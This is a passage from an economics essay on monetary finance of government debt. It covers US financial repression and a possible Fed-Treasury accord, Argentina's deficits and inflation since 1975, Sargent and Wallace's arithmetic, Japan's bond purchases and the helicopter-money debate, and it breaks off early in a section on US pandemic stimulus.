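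Other rules also kept rates low. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) uses the term financial repression for policies that hold interest rates below market levels and leave savers with few alternatives. The United States limited the interest that banks could pay on savings and banned private holdings of gold until the end of 1974. Reinhart and Sbrancia estimate that low rates saved the US government between 1 and 2.1 percent of GDP a year from 1945 to 1980. The lower figure assumes that real interest rates in a free market would have been 1 percent, and the higher figure assumes 3 percent. Their 2011 draft had put the yearly gain from negative real rates alone at 3 to 4 percent of GDP, so the estimates are sensitive to method. Savers paid for these gains through lower returns, which few would have noticed as a tax.

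### A new accord?

In July 2025, ten months before he became Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh called for a new accord like the one of 1951. He suggested that the Fed and the Treasury should tell investors their target size for the Fed's balance sheet (its bonds and other assets, and the money it has issued against them). Warsh has long argued that the Fed owns too much government debt.

Shrinking those holdings is one of his main priorities, but when the Fed sells a bond, the buyer's bank loses reserves, and a shortage of reserves disrupted markets in 2019 during an earlier reduction. *To shrink the balance sheet, Fed must move past 2019 fears* (Campbell, 2026) presents a repeat as the main danger. *As the Fed rethinks its balance sheet, all eyes are on liabilities* (Campbell, 2026) reports that academics and analysts see the key to shrinking the holdings as changes to liquidity rules, which lead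 banks to keep large amounts of cash or assets they can sell quickly. If banks needed fewer reserves, the Fed could own fewer bonds without causing a shortage.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants lower yields on long-term debt, but private investors must be persuaded to hold every bond the Fed gives up. The Treasury can reduce the supply of long bonds by buying them back and issuing short-term bills instead. It can't create money, however, so it can't offer to buy without limit as the Fed did in 1942. International Business Times' *Bessent Wants to Bring Treasury Yields Down. Warsh Could Complicate the Plan* (2026) therefore concludes that a sustained effort to lower yields could eventually require the Fed's help.

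Brooks thought the Fed and the Treasury were already cooperating by late August. He traces the summer's events to the Fed's meeting on 29 July, when Warsh sounded relaxed about inflation and long-term yields jumped. The Treasury then bought some of its own bonds. Brooks saw Warsh's tougher speech on 28 August as aimed at long-term yields, so he thought investors were wrong to take it as a sign of higher short-term rates. The Fed did raise its rate in September, as those investors had expected.

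Brooks infers this accord from how officials behaved and cites no signed text. *Kevin Warsh's Quiet Fed in a Face-Off with Bessent's Treasury* (2026), a commentary published by Watching America on 9 September, still described the Fed and the Treasury as opponents.

Supporters can argue that a written agreement with the Treasury would protect the Fed, because a future president would find it harder to demand more bond purchases if the agreement limited them to what banks need and to emergencies. The Accord of 1951 was also an agreement with the Treasury, and it left the Fed freer than before. Critics can reply that the Fed also agreed to the cap of 1942. Buying and selling bonds affects interest rates, so a Treasury secretary with a say over the size of the Fed's balance sheet would have some influence over monetary policy.

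Warsh's aim of a smaller balance sheet also conflicts with Bessent's aim of lower yields. Under an accord that served both, the Treasury would probably borrow more through short-term bills, which would expose the budget to every rise in the Fed's interest rate. The Treasury would then have a stronger reason to resist those rises, as it did under Snyder.

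## Argentina since 1975: printing money when lenders refuse

Unlike Truman's Treasury, which could always find buyers for its bonds, Argentine governments have several times run out of willing lenders and covered their deficits with money from the central bank. According to Ocampo's *Fiscal and Monetary Anomie in Argentina* (2021), the treasury could still borrow for the long term in pesos at 4 to 5 percent a year in 1945. Inflation has averaged 143 percent a year since then, though a few extreme years raise the average.

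Buera and Nicolini (2019), in *The Monetary and Fiscal History of Argentina, 1960-2017*, count three periods of hyperinflation, two government defaults and three banking crises. Between 1969 and 1991 governments removed thirteen zeros from the currency, so one new peso was worth 10 trillion old ones. Buera and Nicolini blame budget deficits for all of this. Their study is the Argentine chapter of *A Monetary and Fiscal History of Latin America*, which Nicolini edited with Timothy Kehoe.

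| Period | Main lender to the government | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| June 1975 to mid-1976 | Central bank | 21% a month |
| 1977 to 1980 | Banks and foreign lenders | 176% a year, falling to 101% |
| September 1983 to June 1985 | Central bank, after the 1982 default | 22% a month |
| July 1989 | Central bank | 197% in one month |
| 1994 to 2001 | Bond investors | Under 5% a year |
| 2023 | Central bank | 211% in the year |

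### Losing the lenders, 1975 to 1988

Government spending regularly exceeded revenue in the decades before 1990. Rodriguez (1991), in *The macroeconomics of the public sector deficit*, found that new money paid for about 70 percent of each extra peso of primary deficit. From 1964 to 1975 the government financed its deficits mainly by creating money, and in the early 1970s price controls hid some of the inflation. When the government lifted the controls in 1975, the price of a dollar rose by about 150 percent. Consumer prices rose by 38 percent in March 1976, the month of a military coup.

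The military government found other lenders, and Dornbusch and de Pablo note that the central bank no longer financed the deficit. Inflation still didn't fall below 100 percent in any year to 1980, so changing lenders wasn't enough to stabilise prices while the deficit continued.

The new lenders left between 1980 and 1982. Powell's *Discussion of the History of Argentina 2* describes the failure of a large bank in March 1980 and of three more soon after. The authorities insured all deposits and eventually liquidated 71 banks, at great cost to the public. At the same time, rising US interest rates made dollar debt more expensive, and the government defaulted in 1982.

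When Raúl Alfonsín's elected government took over in December 1983, it inherited a foreign debt of $45 billion, about 70 percent of GDP, according to Rossi's *Argentina* (2026). The deficit was 7 to 8 percent of GDP, or 15 percent including the central bank's losses. Money creation couldn't steadily pay for that much, because people hold less money when inflation is high. *Seigniorage and Inflation* (Kiguel and Neumeyer 1995) puts the most it could raise in the long run at somewhat more than 6 percent of GDP. By May 1985 the monetary base could buy only 27 percent of what it had bought fifteen months earlier, according to Ocampo's *A Brief History of Hyperinflation in Argentina* (2021).

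In June 1985 Alfonsín introduced a new currency, the austral, along with price controls and a promise of austerity. Monthly inflation fell from 30.5 percent to single digits. The primary deficit became a surplus, partly because taxes now kept their value until the treasury collected them, but the improvement didn't last.

Meanwhile, the central bank was borrowing from commercial banks to withdraw some of the money it had created. Rodriguez estimates that this borrowing took up about 80 percent of the private banks' lending capacity. The central bank paid interest on these loans, so a rise in interest rates meant to reduce spending also increased the public sector's deficit.

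### Sargent and Wallace's arithmetic

In 1981 the economists Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace published "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic", which explains why tight money can fail in a country like this. The argument starts from the debt equation. Let b be government debt, d the primary deficit and s seigniorage, all as shares of GDP. Let r be the interest rate after inflation and g the real growth rate. Next year's debt ratio is then:

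b(next year) = b × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + d − s

1. The debt ratio stays constant only if the central bank creates enough money to cover the primary deficit and the part of the interest that growth doesn't offset. That amount is s = d + b × (r − g)/(1 + g).
2. If the central bank creates less, the government borrows the difference. When r exceeds g, interest on the extra debt makes next year's gap larger.
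3. Lenders will hold only so much debt. Once the ratio reaches their limit, B, the government can't let it rise any further.
4. If the government still won't cut the deficit, new money has to cover d + B × (r − g)/(1 + g). B is larger than the original debt, so this is more than the central bank would have needed to create at the start.

Suppose a government has a debt of 50 percent of GDP and a primary deficit of 2 percent. It pays 5 percent real interest, the economy grows by 2 percent, and lenders stop lending when the debt reaches 80 percent of GDP. People always hold base money worth 10 percent of GDP.

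| | Money creation holds debt at 50% | Tight money first |
|---|---|---|
| New money a year, first ten years | 3.5% of GDP | 1% of GDP |
| Inflation, first ten years | about 32% | about 8% |
| Debt after ten years | 50% | 78% |
| New money a year, once debt reaches 80% | 3.5% of GDP | 4.4% of GDP |
| Inflation from then on | about 32% | about 41% |

Tight money lowers inflation for ten years but then leaves it permanently higher. Even the temporary reduction may not happen, because people who foresee the later inflation will want to hold less money now, and their spending raises prices at once. Sargent and Wallace made this point with what became known as their "spectacular" example. Werning's (2024) *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"* offers a variant that strengthens their conclusions.

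The argument depends on whether the government or the central bank moves first. *Comment on T. J. Sargent and N. Wallace* describes the government as the leader, which chooses its deficits, and the central bank as the follower, which must supply the money to cover any shortfall. This arrangement is called fiscal dominance. If the central bank could commit itself first, the government would have to cut its deficit or default.

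The fixed debt limit is also a simplification, and it makes Argentina's position look safer than it was, because lenders' limits can drop suddenly. In the tight-money case, debt is 63 percent of GDP after five years. If lenders then lowered their limit to 50 percent, the government would need to raise about 17 percent of GDP by printing money in a single year, nearly three times the most that Kiguel and Neumeyer thought Argentina could raise steadily. The model also assumes that inflation can't shrink the debt, which is more realistic for a country that borrows in dollars than for the United States in the 1940s, whose bonds paid fixed sums in its own currency.

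The result changes if growth exceeds the interest rate, because the debt ratio then settles at a finite level. With 1 percent interest, 4 percent growth and the same deficit and money creation as in the tight-money case, debt would drift down from 50 to about 35 percent of GDP, and the central bank could stay tight forever. Larger deficits can still push debt past the limit. A primary deficit of 4 percent would take it to 104 percent. Andolfatto (2021), in *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?*, uses a model of this kind to explain how low inflation and low interest rates can coexist with high primary deficits.

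Even with unfavourable interest rates, the effect may be small where seigniorage is a minor source of revenue. Dotsey (1996), in *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, fitted a model to the US economy and found that monetary policies that respond to debt produced much the same results as policies that ignore it.

### Hyperinflation without a growing deficit

In February 1989 the Argentine central bank let the currency float, and the price of dollars soared. Consumer prices rose by 197 percent in July. By then Alfonsín had handed power early to Carlos Menem, a Peronist who had promised a huge wage increase. A second burst of hyperinflation followed within months. In January 1990 Menem's government forced depositors to accept long-term dollar bonds in place of most of their time deposits, which wiped out much of the central bank's debt to the banks.

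Calvo points out in *Discussion of the History of Argentina 1* that Argentina's deficit trended downward from 1975 to 1989, while annual inflation reached 16,000 percent. Under Sargent and Wallace's theory, one would expect a large deficit behind such inflation. Calvo calls such episodes inflation explosions and thinks financial causes usually matter more in them than the primary deficit.

Poor data may explain part of the puzzle. Kiguel and Neumeyer couldn't compile consistent budget figures up to 1989, but other series suggested to them that public finances worsened in 1988 and again in 1989. Official deficits also leave out many costs. *Lessons from the Monetary and Fiscal History of Latin America* (Esquivel, Kehoe and Nicolini, 2019), the last chapter of the book, adds these as a residual, which for Mexico in 1982 came to 13.6 percent of GDP, compared with a recorded primary deficit of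 3.4 percent. In Argentina, similar costs included the central bank's guarantees to banks and its interest payments.

Expectations probably explain some of the rest. In Sargent and Wallace's model, prices can rise today because people expect money creation later, so the current deficit is a poor guide to current inflation. Calvo notes that Menem's campaign had hinted at default. Powell adds that the budget equation doesn't establish causation, because high inflation itself reduces output and tax revenue. Neither point rules out deficits as a cause. Argentina could not have kept inflation near 20 percent a month for nearly two years without creating money, and the government needed that money because nobody else would lend it enough.

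### The law of 1991 and its collapse

In March 1991 Congress passed the convertibility law, which fixed the currency to the dollar and required the central bank to hold reserves against the money it issued. According to Powell, foreign reserves had to cover 80 percent of the monetary base at first and two-thirds later, and the Argentine government's dollar bonds could make up the rest. The central bank could therefore do little to finance deficits. In Sargent and Wallace's terms, the law was meant to make the central bank move first.

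Inflation fell below 5 percent by 1994, and foreign investors started lending again. The government didn't use the good years to reduce its dependence on foreign loans. The economy grew by 5.5 percent in 1996 and by more than 8 percent in 1997, yet the government ran a primary deficit of 1 percent of GDP in 1996 and a primary surplus of only 0.3 percent in 1997.

Lenders became wary after Russia defaulted in 1998 and Brazil devalued in 1999. Calvo attributes the 2001 crisis mainly to a soaring interest bill rather than a spending spree, and Powell thinks a fairly small adjustment could have saved the currency arrangement even in early 2001. Schenone (2021), in *Sistema monetario y déficit*, concludes that no monetary system survives a persistent and rising deficit. Depositors ran on the banks four times, the government defaulted in December 2001, and a dollar soon cost more than four pesos.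 Because the government mostly could not print money, reaching the debt limit led first to default and then to inflation.

### The return to central bank money

After the default, the budget was in surplus or close to balance until 2010, when deficits began to grow. Private foreign lenders were still mostly unavailable, so the central bank again financed the treasury. The government distorted the official price index from 2007 to 2015, so it can't be used to judge the effect on inflation in those years.

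President Mauricio Macri, who took office in December 2015, tried to fund the deficit by borrowing from foreign investors instead of the central bank. He cut some energy subsidies but also cut taxes and raised pensions, and the primary deficit rose from 3.8 percent of GDP in 2015 to 5.2 percent in 2016, according to MercoPress (2019). Investors lent his government large sums in dollars. In 2018 they stopped, the peso fell sharply, and Argentina had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

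Spain had run larger primary deficits, averaging 8.8 percent of GDP a year from 2009 to 2014, and its debt rose from 39.5 to 100.4 percent of GDP. It went through a severe recession, but it could still borrow and had no burst of inflation.

In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Argentina had a deficit of 8.5 percent of GDP and very limited access to credit, and its money supply was growing by 80 percent a year. The central bank again issued interest-bearing notes to absorb part of the new money. By late 2023 it was paying 133 percent a year on them, largely by creating more money, the same problem that Rodriguez had described in the 1980s. Ocampo's *Brief History* had warned that a new hyperinflation might be coming. Consumer prices rose by 211 percent in 2023, well short of Cagan's threshold for hyperinflation of 50 percent a month.

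### After the central bank stopped lending

Javier Milei, a libertarian economist, became president in December 2023 and devalued the peso by more than half within days. Prices rose 25.5 percent that month. He ended the central bank's loans to the treasury and turned a primary deficit of nearly 3 percent of GDP in 2023 into a surplus of 1.8 percent in 2024. In July 2024 the treasury took over the central bank's remaining interest-bearing debt to the banks.

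Part of the cut in spending came from inflation. Pensions and other payments that rose with past inflation made up 39 percent of the central government's primary spending in 2023. If prices rise by 25 percent before such a payment is adjusted, it loses a fifth of its real value. The effect reverses as inflation slows, because the payments then rise faster than current prices. The government therefore also needed lasting cuts in public works, subsidies and transfers to the provinces. More than half of the population was below the official poverty line in the first half of 2024.

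Inflation fell to 118 percent in 2024 and 31.5 percent in 2025, but then stopped falling. Prices rose 33.1 percent in the twelve months to October 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Argentina October Inflation Rises to 2.2%*). In the first ten months of 2026 they rose 26.3 percent, or about 2.4 percent a month (ANDigital, 2026, *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2% y acumula 26,3%*). Milei has conceded that prices are rising faster than he expected (Eterovich, 2026, *Inflación de noviembre*). Private forecasters put November's increase at about 1.8 percent, which would still be about 24 percent a year if it continued.

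Argentine inflation falls slowly partly because many prices and payments are tied to past inflation. Analysts quoted in *Inflación y elecciones* (Meanios, 2026) blame indexed utility charges and pressure on the peso, and expect inflation at the 2027 election to be similar to today's. Housing and utility prices rose most in October, by 4.2 percent, while core inflation was the lowest since July 2025. Some of the remaining inflation may therefore result from repairing the budget, since smaller subsidies mean higher bills.

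Private lenders haven't fully returned either. On 30 November 2026 Argentina's dollar bonds yielded 9.6 percentage points more than US treasury bonds, according to the country-risk figure published with Slucki (2026), *La inflación bajó en noviembre, pero se mantiene cerca del 2%*. If a government owed 50 percent of GDP and refinanced all of it at that premium, the premium alone would cost 4.8 percent of GDP a year. EconoTimes' *Argentina Inflation Tops Forecast as Core Rate Hits 15-Month Low* (2026) links a recent rise in the premium to doubts about Milei's re-election. Investors have to judge whether the next government will keep the budget balanced, and a higher premium makes balancing it harder.

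## Japan since 1999: very large bond purchases and little inflation

Japan's government could always borrow, whereas Argentina's governments turned to their central bank when lenders refused them. Investors kept buying Japan's ten-year bonds at yields of around 2 percent or less even after its debt passed twice GDP. The Bank of Japan nevertheless created enough money to buy about half of all the government's bonds, and for two decades prices hardly rose. Japan is therefore the best evidence for the idea that a government can safely create money when prices are falling.

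### Deflation and the zero lower bound

Japanese land and share prices collapsed after 1990, and by 2003 they were between a quarter and a third of their peaks. The collapse left banks with loans that borrowers couldn't repay, and several large lenders failed in 1997 and 1998. Consumer prices then began to fall. In *Some Thoughts on Monetary Policy in Japan*, a speech he gave in Tokyo as a Fed governor, Bernanke (2003) said they had fallen 5½ percent over the previous five years on one measure, or about 1 percent a year. Wages had fallen by 4½ percent. The government's deficit was about 8 percent of GDP, debt service took a fifth of the central budget, and an ageing population would add to the burden.

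The Bank of Japan cut its interest rate almost to zero in February 1999. It couldn't cut the rate much further, because savers who face a negative rate can hold banknotes instead of deposits. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound.

Deflation makes the limit more harmful. When prices fall by 1 percent a year, a loan at zero interest still costs the borrower 1 percent after inflation. Suppose firms will invest enough to keep everyone employed only if the interest rate after inflation is minus 2 percent. A rate of zero is then 3 points too high, and the central bank can't cut it any further.

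### From QE to a yield cap

In March 2001 the Bank of Japan began the first programme of quantitative easing. It stopped targeting an interest rate and bought bonds and bills until banks' reserves reached a set amount, which it raised from 5 trillion yen to between 30 and 35 trillion by 2004. By 2006 consumer prices had roughly stopped falling, and the Bank withdrew most of the new reserves within a few months. Angry Bear's *Michael Woodford and Adair Turner Agree* quotes a critic who calls this withdrawal a mistake, because deeper deflation returned after the financial crisis of 2008. The worldwide recession would probably have lowered Japanese prices anyway, but investors had seen the Bank withdraw the money it had created.

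Shinzo Abe became prime minister in December 2012 after campaigning for much looser monetary policy. In April 2013 the Bank of Japan, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, promised to double the monetary base and reach 2 percent inflation within about two years. In October 2014 it decided to increase its bond holdings by 80 trillion yen a year. That was roughly twice what the government was borrowing to cover its deficits, so the Bank had to buy many bonds from investors who already owned them.

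| End of year | Monetary base, trillions of yen | Bank of Japan's share of government bonds | Average yearly inflation since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 138 | about 12% | −0.3% (from 2000) |
| 2016 | 437 | about 40% | 0.9% |
| 2019 | 518 | about 45% | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 670 | about 48% | −0.1% |
| 2023 | about 670 | about 54% | 2.9% |

In the nine years to 2021 the monetary base grew almost fivefold while consumer prices rose by less than 6 percent. Sales tax increases account for perhaps half of the rise in prices.

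In January 2016 the Bank announced that it would charge banks 0.1 percent on a small part of their reserves, and in September it promised to hold the yield on ten-year government bonds at about zero. Two years later it was still pledging to add about 80 trillion yen of bonds a year (Mehta, 2018, *BoJ keeps policy unchanged, as widely expected*), but its holdings were growing at well under half that pace. Investors expected so little inflation that few wanted to sell at the capped yield. The Bank could therefore keep its promise with relatively small purchases, as the Fed had while Americans still expected prices to fall after the war.

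The cap became hard to maintain in 2022, when inflation returned and other central banks raised their rates. Investors bet that the Bank would have to raise or abandon the cap, and in January 2023 alone the Bank bought more than 20 trillion yen of bonds to defend it. The Bank raised the cap from 0.25 to 0.5 percent in December 2022 and to about 1 percent during 2023, then abandoned it in March 2024.

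### Why prices barely moved

Japan's annual output was worth about 500 trillion yen in 2012 and 550 trillion in 2021. Over the same period, annual spending per yen of base money fell from 3.6 yen to 0.8 yen. In the quantity equation, this fall in velocity offset nearly all the growth in base money.

When a pension fund sells the Bank of Japan a bond for 100 million yen, it ends up with a bank deposit instead of the bond. The fund is no richer, so it has little reason to spend more. Its bank gains 100 million yen of excess reserves, which are reserves it doesn't need for payments or to meet legal requirements. If short-term government bills paid 5 percent, the bank and its competitors would swap their excess reserves for bills until interest rates fell. When bills pay nothing, the bank loses nothing by keeping the reserves.

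Extra reserves don't create borrowers either. A bank lends when it finds a customer who wants a loan and will probably repay it, and after 1990 many Japanese firms were paying off debt. Kuttner and Posen (2001) found that money still anchored prices in Japan but that the banks' distress had weakened monetary policy. They judged that even aggressive purchases were very unlikely to cause rapid inflation, and inflation did stay low over the next twenty years.

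The purchases had some effect. The yen fell sharply in 2013, share prices rose, and mild deflation gave way to mild inflation. The inflation of 2022 came mostly from abroad, through higher fuel and food prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Bank's policy added to it by keeping Japanese interest rates near zero while American rates rose, which weakened the yen and raised import prices further. But the monetary base was no larger at the end of 2023 than two years earlier, so the quantity of new money is a poor explanation for when inflation rose.

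### Whether this was monetisation

There is a reasonable case for calling Japan's bond purchases monetisation. The central bank created money, bought about half of the government's bonds with it, and still held most of them more than a decade later. The government paid interest on those bonds to the central bank, which returned most of its profits to the treasury. For most of that time, the Bank paid almost no interest on the reserves it had created.

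Japan's bond purchases were not monetisation if the term requires that nobody intends to withdraw the money. The Bank of Japan bought the bonds in the market to raise inflation, and began to scale back its purchases once inflation had arrived. The government also saved less than the scale of the purchases suggests. It could have sold short-term bills to the public at zero interest or less, so the reserves the Bank created to buy the bonds were hardly cheaper than ordinary short-term borrowing. Now that rates have risen, the Bank pays interest on those reserves, which makes them equivalent to such borrowing.

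Banknotes are different because they never pay interest. Notes in circulation grew from about 87 trillion yen in 2012 to about 125 trillion in 2023, which gave the state roughly 0.6 percent of GDP a year. This increase made up about 7 percent of the new base money. On the stricter definition, it was the only clear monetisation, and it happened because people chose to hold more cash.

### The case for deliberate helicopter money

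Japan's purchases put new money into the accounts of people who sold bonds. Several economists argued that Japan should also have given new money to households and promised never to take it back. Bernanke had mentioned a tax cut financed with new money in a 2002 speech about American deflation, which earned him the nickname "Helicopter Ben". He later recommended in Tokyo that the government cut taxes and the Bank of Japan buy bonds of the same value and keep them.

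Bernanke thought that ordinary tax cuts had done little in Japan partly because people knew how large the debt was and saved the money to pay future taxes, a reaction economists call Ricardian equivalence. In his view, if the central bank bought the new debt and kept it permanently, people would have no reason to expect higher taxes and would spend more. He argued that the plan would also lower the ratio of debt to GDP. Suppose private investors hold debt worth 100 percent of GDP, the government cuts taxes by 5 percent of GDP, and the extra spending raises nominal GDP by 3 percent. The ratio falls to about 97 percent if the central bank finances the tax cut with new money, but rises to about 102 percent if the government sells bonds to private investors.

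He also wanted the Bank to target a price level instead of an inflation rate. The target would start from prices in 1998 and rise by 1 percent a year. On the measure that had fallen by 5½ percent, prices were already about 10 percent below that path in 2003. Each further year of deflation would widen the gap and commit the Bank to more inflation later, whereas an inflation target would not require it to make up for past misses. Once people expected the higher inflation, the interest rate after inflation would fall even though the Bank's own rate was stuck at zero.

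The economist Willem Buiter later set out why permanent money should raise spending. Suppose the government gives households 100 yen and pays for it by issuing a bond that pays 2 percent interest forever. Taxpayers must cover 2 yen of interest a year, and at a 2 percent interest rate those payments are worth 100 yen today, so households as a group gain nothing. If the government instead pays with banknotes that it never withdraws, taxpayers have no interest to cover. At existing prices households are 100 yen richer, and they will spend some of it until prices or output rise.

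Buiter (2014) argues in *The Simple Analytics of Helicopter Money* that this reasoning can hold even if interest rates stay at zero for ever and the government has no interest to save, because the state never has to repay banknotes as it does bonds. A 10,000-yen note is an asset to its holder, but the state never owes anything in exchange for it. He adds two other conditions: people must want money for some reason besides the interest it pays, such as making payments, and money must have value. If all three conditions hold, he concludes, deflation is the government's choice.

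In *The effects of a money-financed fiscal stimulus*, Galí (2020) tested the idea in a standard model where firms change prices only occasionally. He compared a stimulus worth 1 percent of output under two arrangements. In one, the government borrows and the central bank keeps inflation at zero whenever it can. In the other, the central bank creates enough money to keep the government's real debt constant. He simulated both in normal times and in a slump that would require an interest rate of minus 2 percent for six quarters.

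| Policy | Paid for with debt | Paid for with new money |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cut, normal times | No effect | Output rises by about 0.5 points at once, and inflation by up to 0.4 points |
| Tax cut, interest rate stuck at zero | No effect | The falls in output and inflation shrink by more than half |
| Government purchases, normal times | Output rises by less than the spending | Output rises by more than the spending |
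| Government purchases, interest rate stuck at zero | Large effect | Slightly larger effect |

New money works in the slump because the money supply is still larger when the economy recovers, which keeps interest rates lower for longer. Households expect this and spend sooner. If firms could change prices freely, the new money would raise prices and leave output unchanged.

The table exaggerates the advantage of new money over debt for tax cuts, because in the model every household saves all of a debt-financed tax cut. Real households that are short of cash spend much of it. Galí says he wanted to understand the mechanism rather than produce realistic numbers. He adds that such a policy would probably be illegal in many countries, and that repeated use would lead people to expect inflation and firms to change prices more often, which would weaken the effect.

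### Whether it would be free

Borio and colleagues object that these models leave out how central banks set interest rates. The models tie a larger stock of money to a particular interest rate or price level, but a central bank that pays interest on reserves can choose its rate and the quantity of reserves separately. Japan has since done this, raising its policy rate from below zero to 1.25 percent while its banks still held hundreds of trillions of yen in excess reserves. A promise never to withdraw reserves therefore guarantees neither low interest rates nor higher prices, and the money is free to the state only if rates stay at zero forever.

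Bernanke returned to the subject in 2016 in Brookings' *What tools does the Fed have left?* and accepted the problem. He proposed that the central bank pay interest on the new reserves and recover the cost through a permanent charge on banks. Borio and colleagues count this charge as tax finance, as they do compulsory reserves that earn no interest.

Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, gives the fullest reply. He agrees that the future tax on banks costs as much as the interest on debt would have, but argues in *Why a future tax on bank credit intermediation does not offset…* that its timing matters. If the government gives someone 10,000 dollars and will reclaim it whatever happens, a careful person may save it all. If the government will reclaim it only after prices have risen, the money repaid will be worth less than the money received, so it makes sense to spend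 some now, and that spending raises prices. The tax on banks works like the second case, because they pay nothing until interest rates have risen.

Turner's argument about a slump is persuasive, but it doesn't depend on who creates the money. A government could also borrow normally and credibly promise to raise taxes only after inflation had recovered. Bernanke similarly concedes that ordinary fiscal stimulus combined with a credibly higher inflation target could do much the same. The advantage of new money would then be mainly political, since legislators who fear a larger debt might approve stimulus financed this way.

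Turner also sees the danger as political. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2016), he agreed that Koichi Hamada, Abe's chief economic adviser, was right to worry that any use of monetary finance would invite too much of it. Bernanke's solution was an account at the Fed that only the Fed could fill, up to a limit, when it judged that the economy needed the money. Congress would then decide how to spend the money, or leave it unspent. This restrains a legislature that wants too much money only while the central bank can refuse to supply it, and Takahashi's successors at the Japanese finance ministry did not let the Bank of Japan refuse.

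In *Japan's wrong way out* (2016), Turner called for the Bank of Japan to go further and permanently write off some of its government bonds. He described a debt trap "so deep that only zero interest rates make it sustainable". Japan never tried the write-off, so it hasn't tested helicopter money. Interest rates have since risen, however, which tests his claim about the debt.

### What leaving zero has cost

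Rate rises began in March 2024, and the pace quickened in 2026 as oil prices rose and the yen weakened.

| Date of decision | Policy rate |
|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | −0.1% |
| March 2024 | 0 to 0.1% |
| July 2024 | 0.25% |
| January 2025 | 0.5% |
| December 2025 | 0.75% |
| June 2026 | 1.0% |
| September 2026 | 1.25% |

In April 2026 three of the nine board members already wanted a rate of 1 percent, according to Jiji Press' *BOJ Keeps Policy Intact amid Middle East Tensions* (2026). September's rise took the rate to a 31-year high, but the yen fell at first, according to AsiaOne's *Bank of Japan lifts rates to 31-year high* (2026). The Bank has reportedly told the government that it intends to raise the rate again at its meeting on 17 and 18 December if share prices allow, according to Kim's *일본은행, 기준금리 1.5%로 인상 방침* ("Bank of Japan plans to raise its key rate to 1.5%", 2026). That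 would make 2026 the first year in 37 years with three rises.

Higher rates reduce the Bank's income, as they did the Fed's. In round numbers, the Bank has roughly 500 trillion yen of bonds earning 0.5 percent, against 120 trillion of banknotes and 380 trillion of reserves. The bonds earn 2.5 trillion yen a year. At a policy rate of 1.25 percent the reserves cost 4.75 trillion, which leaves a loss of 2.25 trillion before other income, such as dividends on the share funds the Bank also owns. Each further quarter-point rise adds almost 1 trillion to the cost. The Bank would have broken even at a rate of about 0.66 percent.

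Bernanke warned in 2003 that the Bank of Japan would lose money on its bonds if it ended deflation. He suggested that the finance ministry swap the fixed interest on those bonds for a floating rate, which would have protected the Bank but moved the loss to the ministry. Taxpayers bear the loss either way, because the government receives less from the Bank or pays it more.

The Bank could avoid some of the cost by owning fewer bonds. In June 2025 it planned to cut its purchases to about 2 trillion yen a month by early 2027 (investingLive, *BOJ leaves policy rate unchanged in June monetary policy decision as expected*, 2025). At that pace, buying 500 trillion yen of bonds would take more than 20 years. Most of the Bank's bonds mature well before then, so its holdings shrink. Private investors have to buy the bonds that the Bank no longer buys, and they want a higher yield. The ten-year yield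 passed 2 percent in December 2025.

The government's own interest bill rises more slowly, because most of its bonds pay fixed rates for years. The draft budget for fiscal 2026 set aside about 31 trillion yen for debt service, of which about 13 trillion was interest. Debt service was 16.8 trillion yen in Bernanke's figures for 2003, and it has since grown from a fifth of the budget to a quarter.

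The debt ratio has still fallen, from about 258 percent of GDP in 2020 to about 230 percent in 2025, because inflation raised nominal GDP growth much more than it raised the average interest rate on the debt. If the government pays 1 percent on average and nominal GDP grows by 4 percent, a debt of 230 percent of GDP falls by almost 7 points a year before counting the primary deficit. So far, Turner has been too pessimistic about what Japan could survive. The gain shrinks as old bonds mature and the government replaces them at higher rates, and it would disappear if the average rate caught up with growth.

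The Bank has raised its rate three times since Sanae Takaichi, who favours higher public spending, became prime minister in October 2025. A central bank under fiscal dominance would have held rates down to limit the government's interest costs. The Bank may face harder decisions next year. EconoTimes' *BOJ Inflation Concerns Could Bring More Japanese Rate Hikes in 2027* (2026) reports that people familiar with the Bank's thinking see government spending as one of the inflation risks that could push rates up further.

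## The pandemic, 2020 to 2022: cheques, bond purchases and inflation in the United States and Indonesia

Most of the money the Bank of Japan created went first to investors who sold it bonds. In 2020 and 2021, the US government sent cash to most American households while the Fed bought more than half of the new federal debt. This is the closest modern test of the cheques Musk later proposed, although it came during a collapse in output rather than a boom. Indonesia's central bank also bought bonds directly from its government in those years, but inflation there stayed much lower.

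### Three rounds of payments

The United States lost 23 million jobs at the start of the pandemic, according to Leith's *What caused the high inflation during the COVID-19 period?* (2023). Congress responded with spending laws worth $2.2 trillion in March 2020, $0.9 trillion in December 2020 and $1.9 trillion in March 2021, which together came to about 23 percent of a year's GDP. Each law included a payment to households.

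| Main month of payment | Per adult | Per child | Total | Consumer price inflation over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | $1,200 | $500 | $271 billion | 0.3% |
| January 2021 | $600 | $600 | $141 billion | 1.4% |
| March 2021 | $1,400 | $1,400 | $402 billion | 2.6% |

The payments shrank for single people who earned more than $75,000 and for couples who earned more than $150,000. A couple with two children and an income below that limit received $11,400 over the three rounds. CRFB's *Breaking Down $800 Billion in Economic Impact Payments* shows that about two-thirds of the money went to taxpayers earning less than $75,000. The tax authority took about four months to send 90 percent of the first round but three to four weeks for each of the others, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation.

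The cheques totalled $814 billion (*Three rounds of stimulus checks*, 2022), about a sixth of the three laws' cost. The rest included unemployment benefits, loans to small firms and grants to states, so the inflation that followed doesn't show the effect of the cheques alone.

The Treasury borrowed the money. Federal debt held outside the government's own trust funds rose from about $17.4 trillion in February 2020 to $23.1 trillion at the end of 2021. Over the same period the Fed's holdings of Treasury securities rose from about $2.5 trillion to $5.7 trillion, an increase equal to 56 percent of the rise in the debt. The Fed bought these securities in the market, at near-zero interest rates, and also added more than $1 trillion of mortgage bonds.

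### One payment through the books

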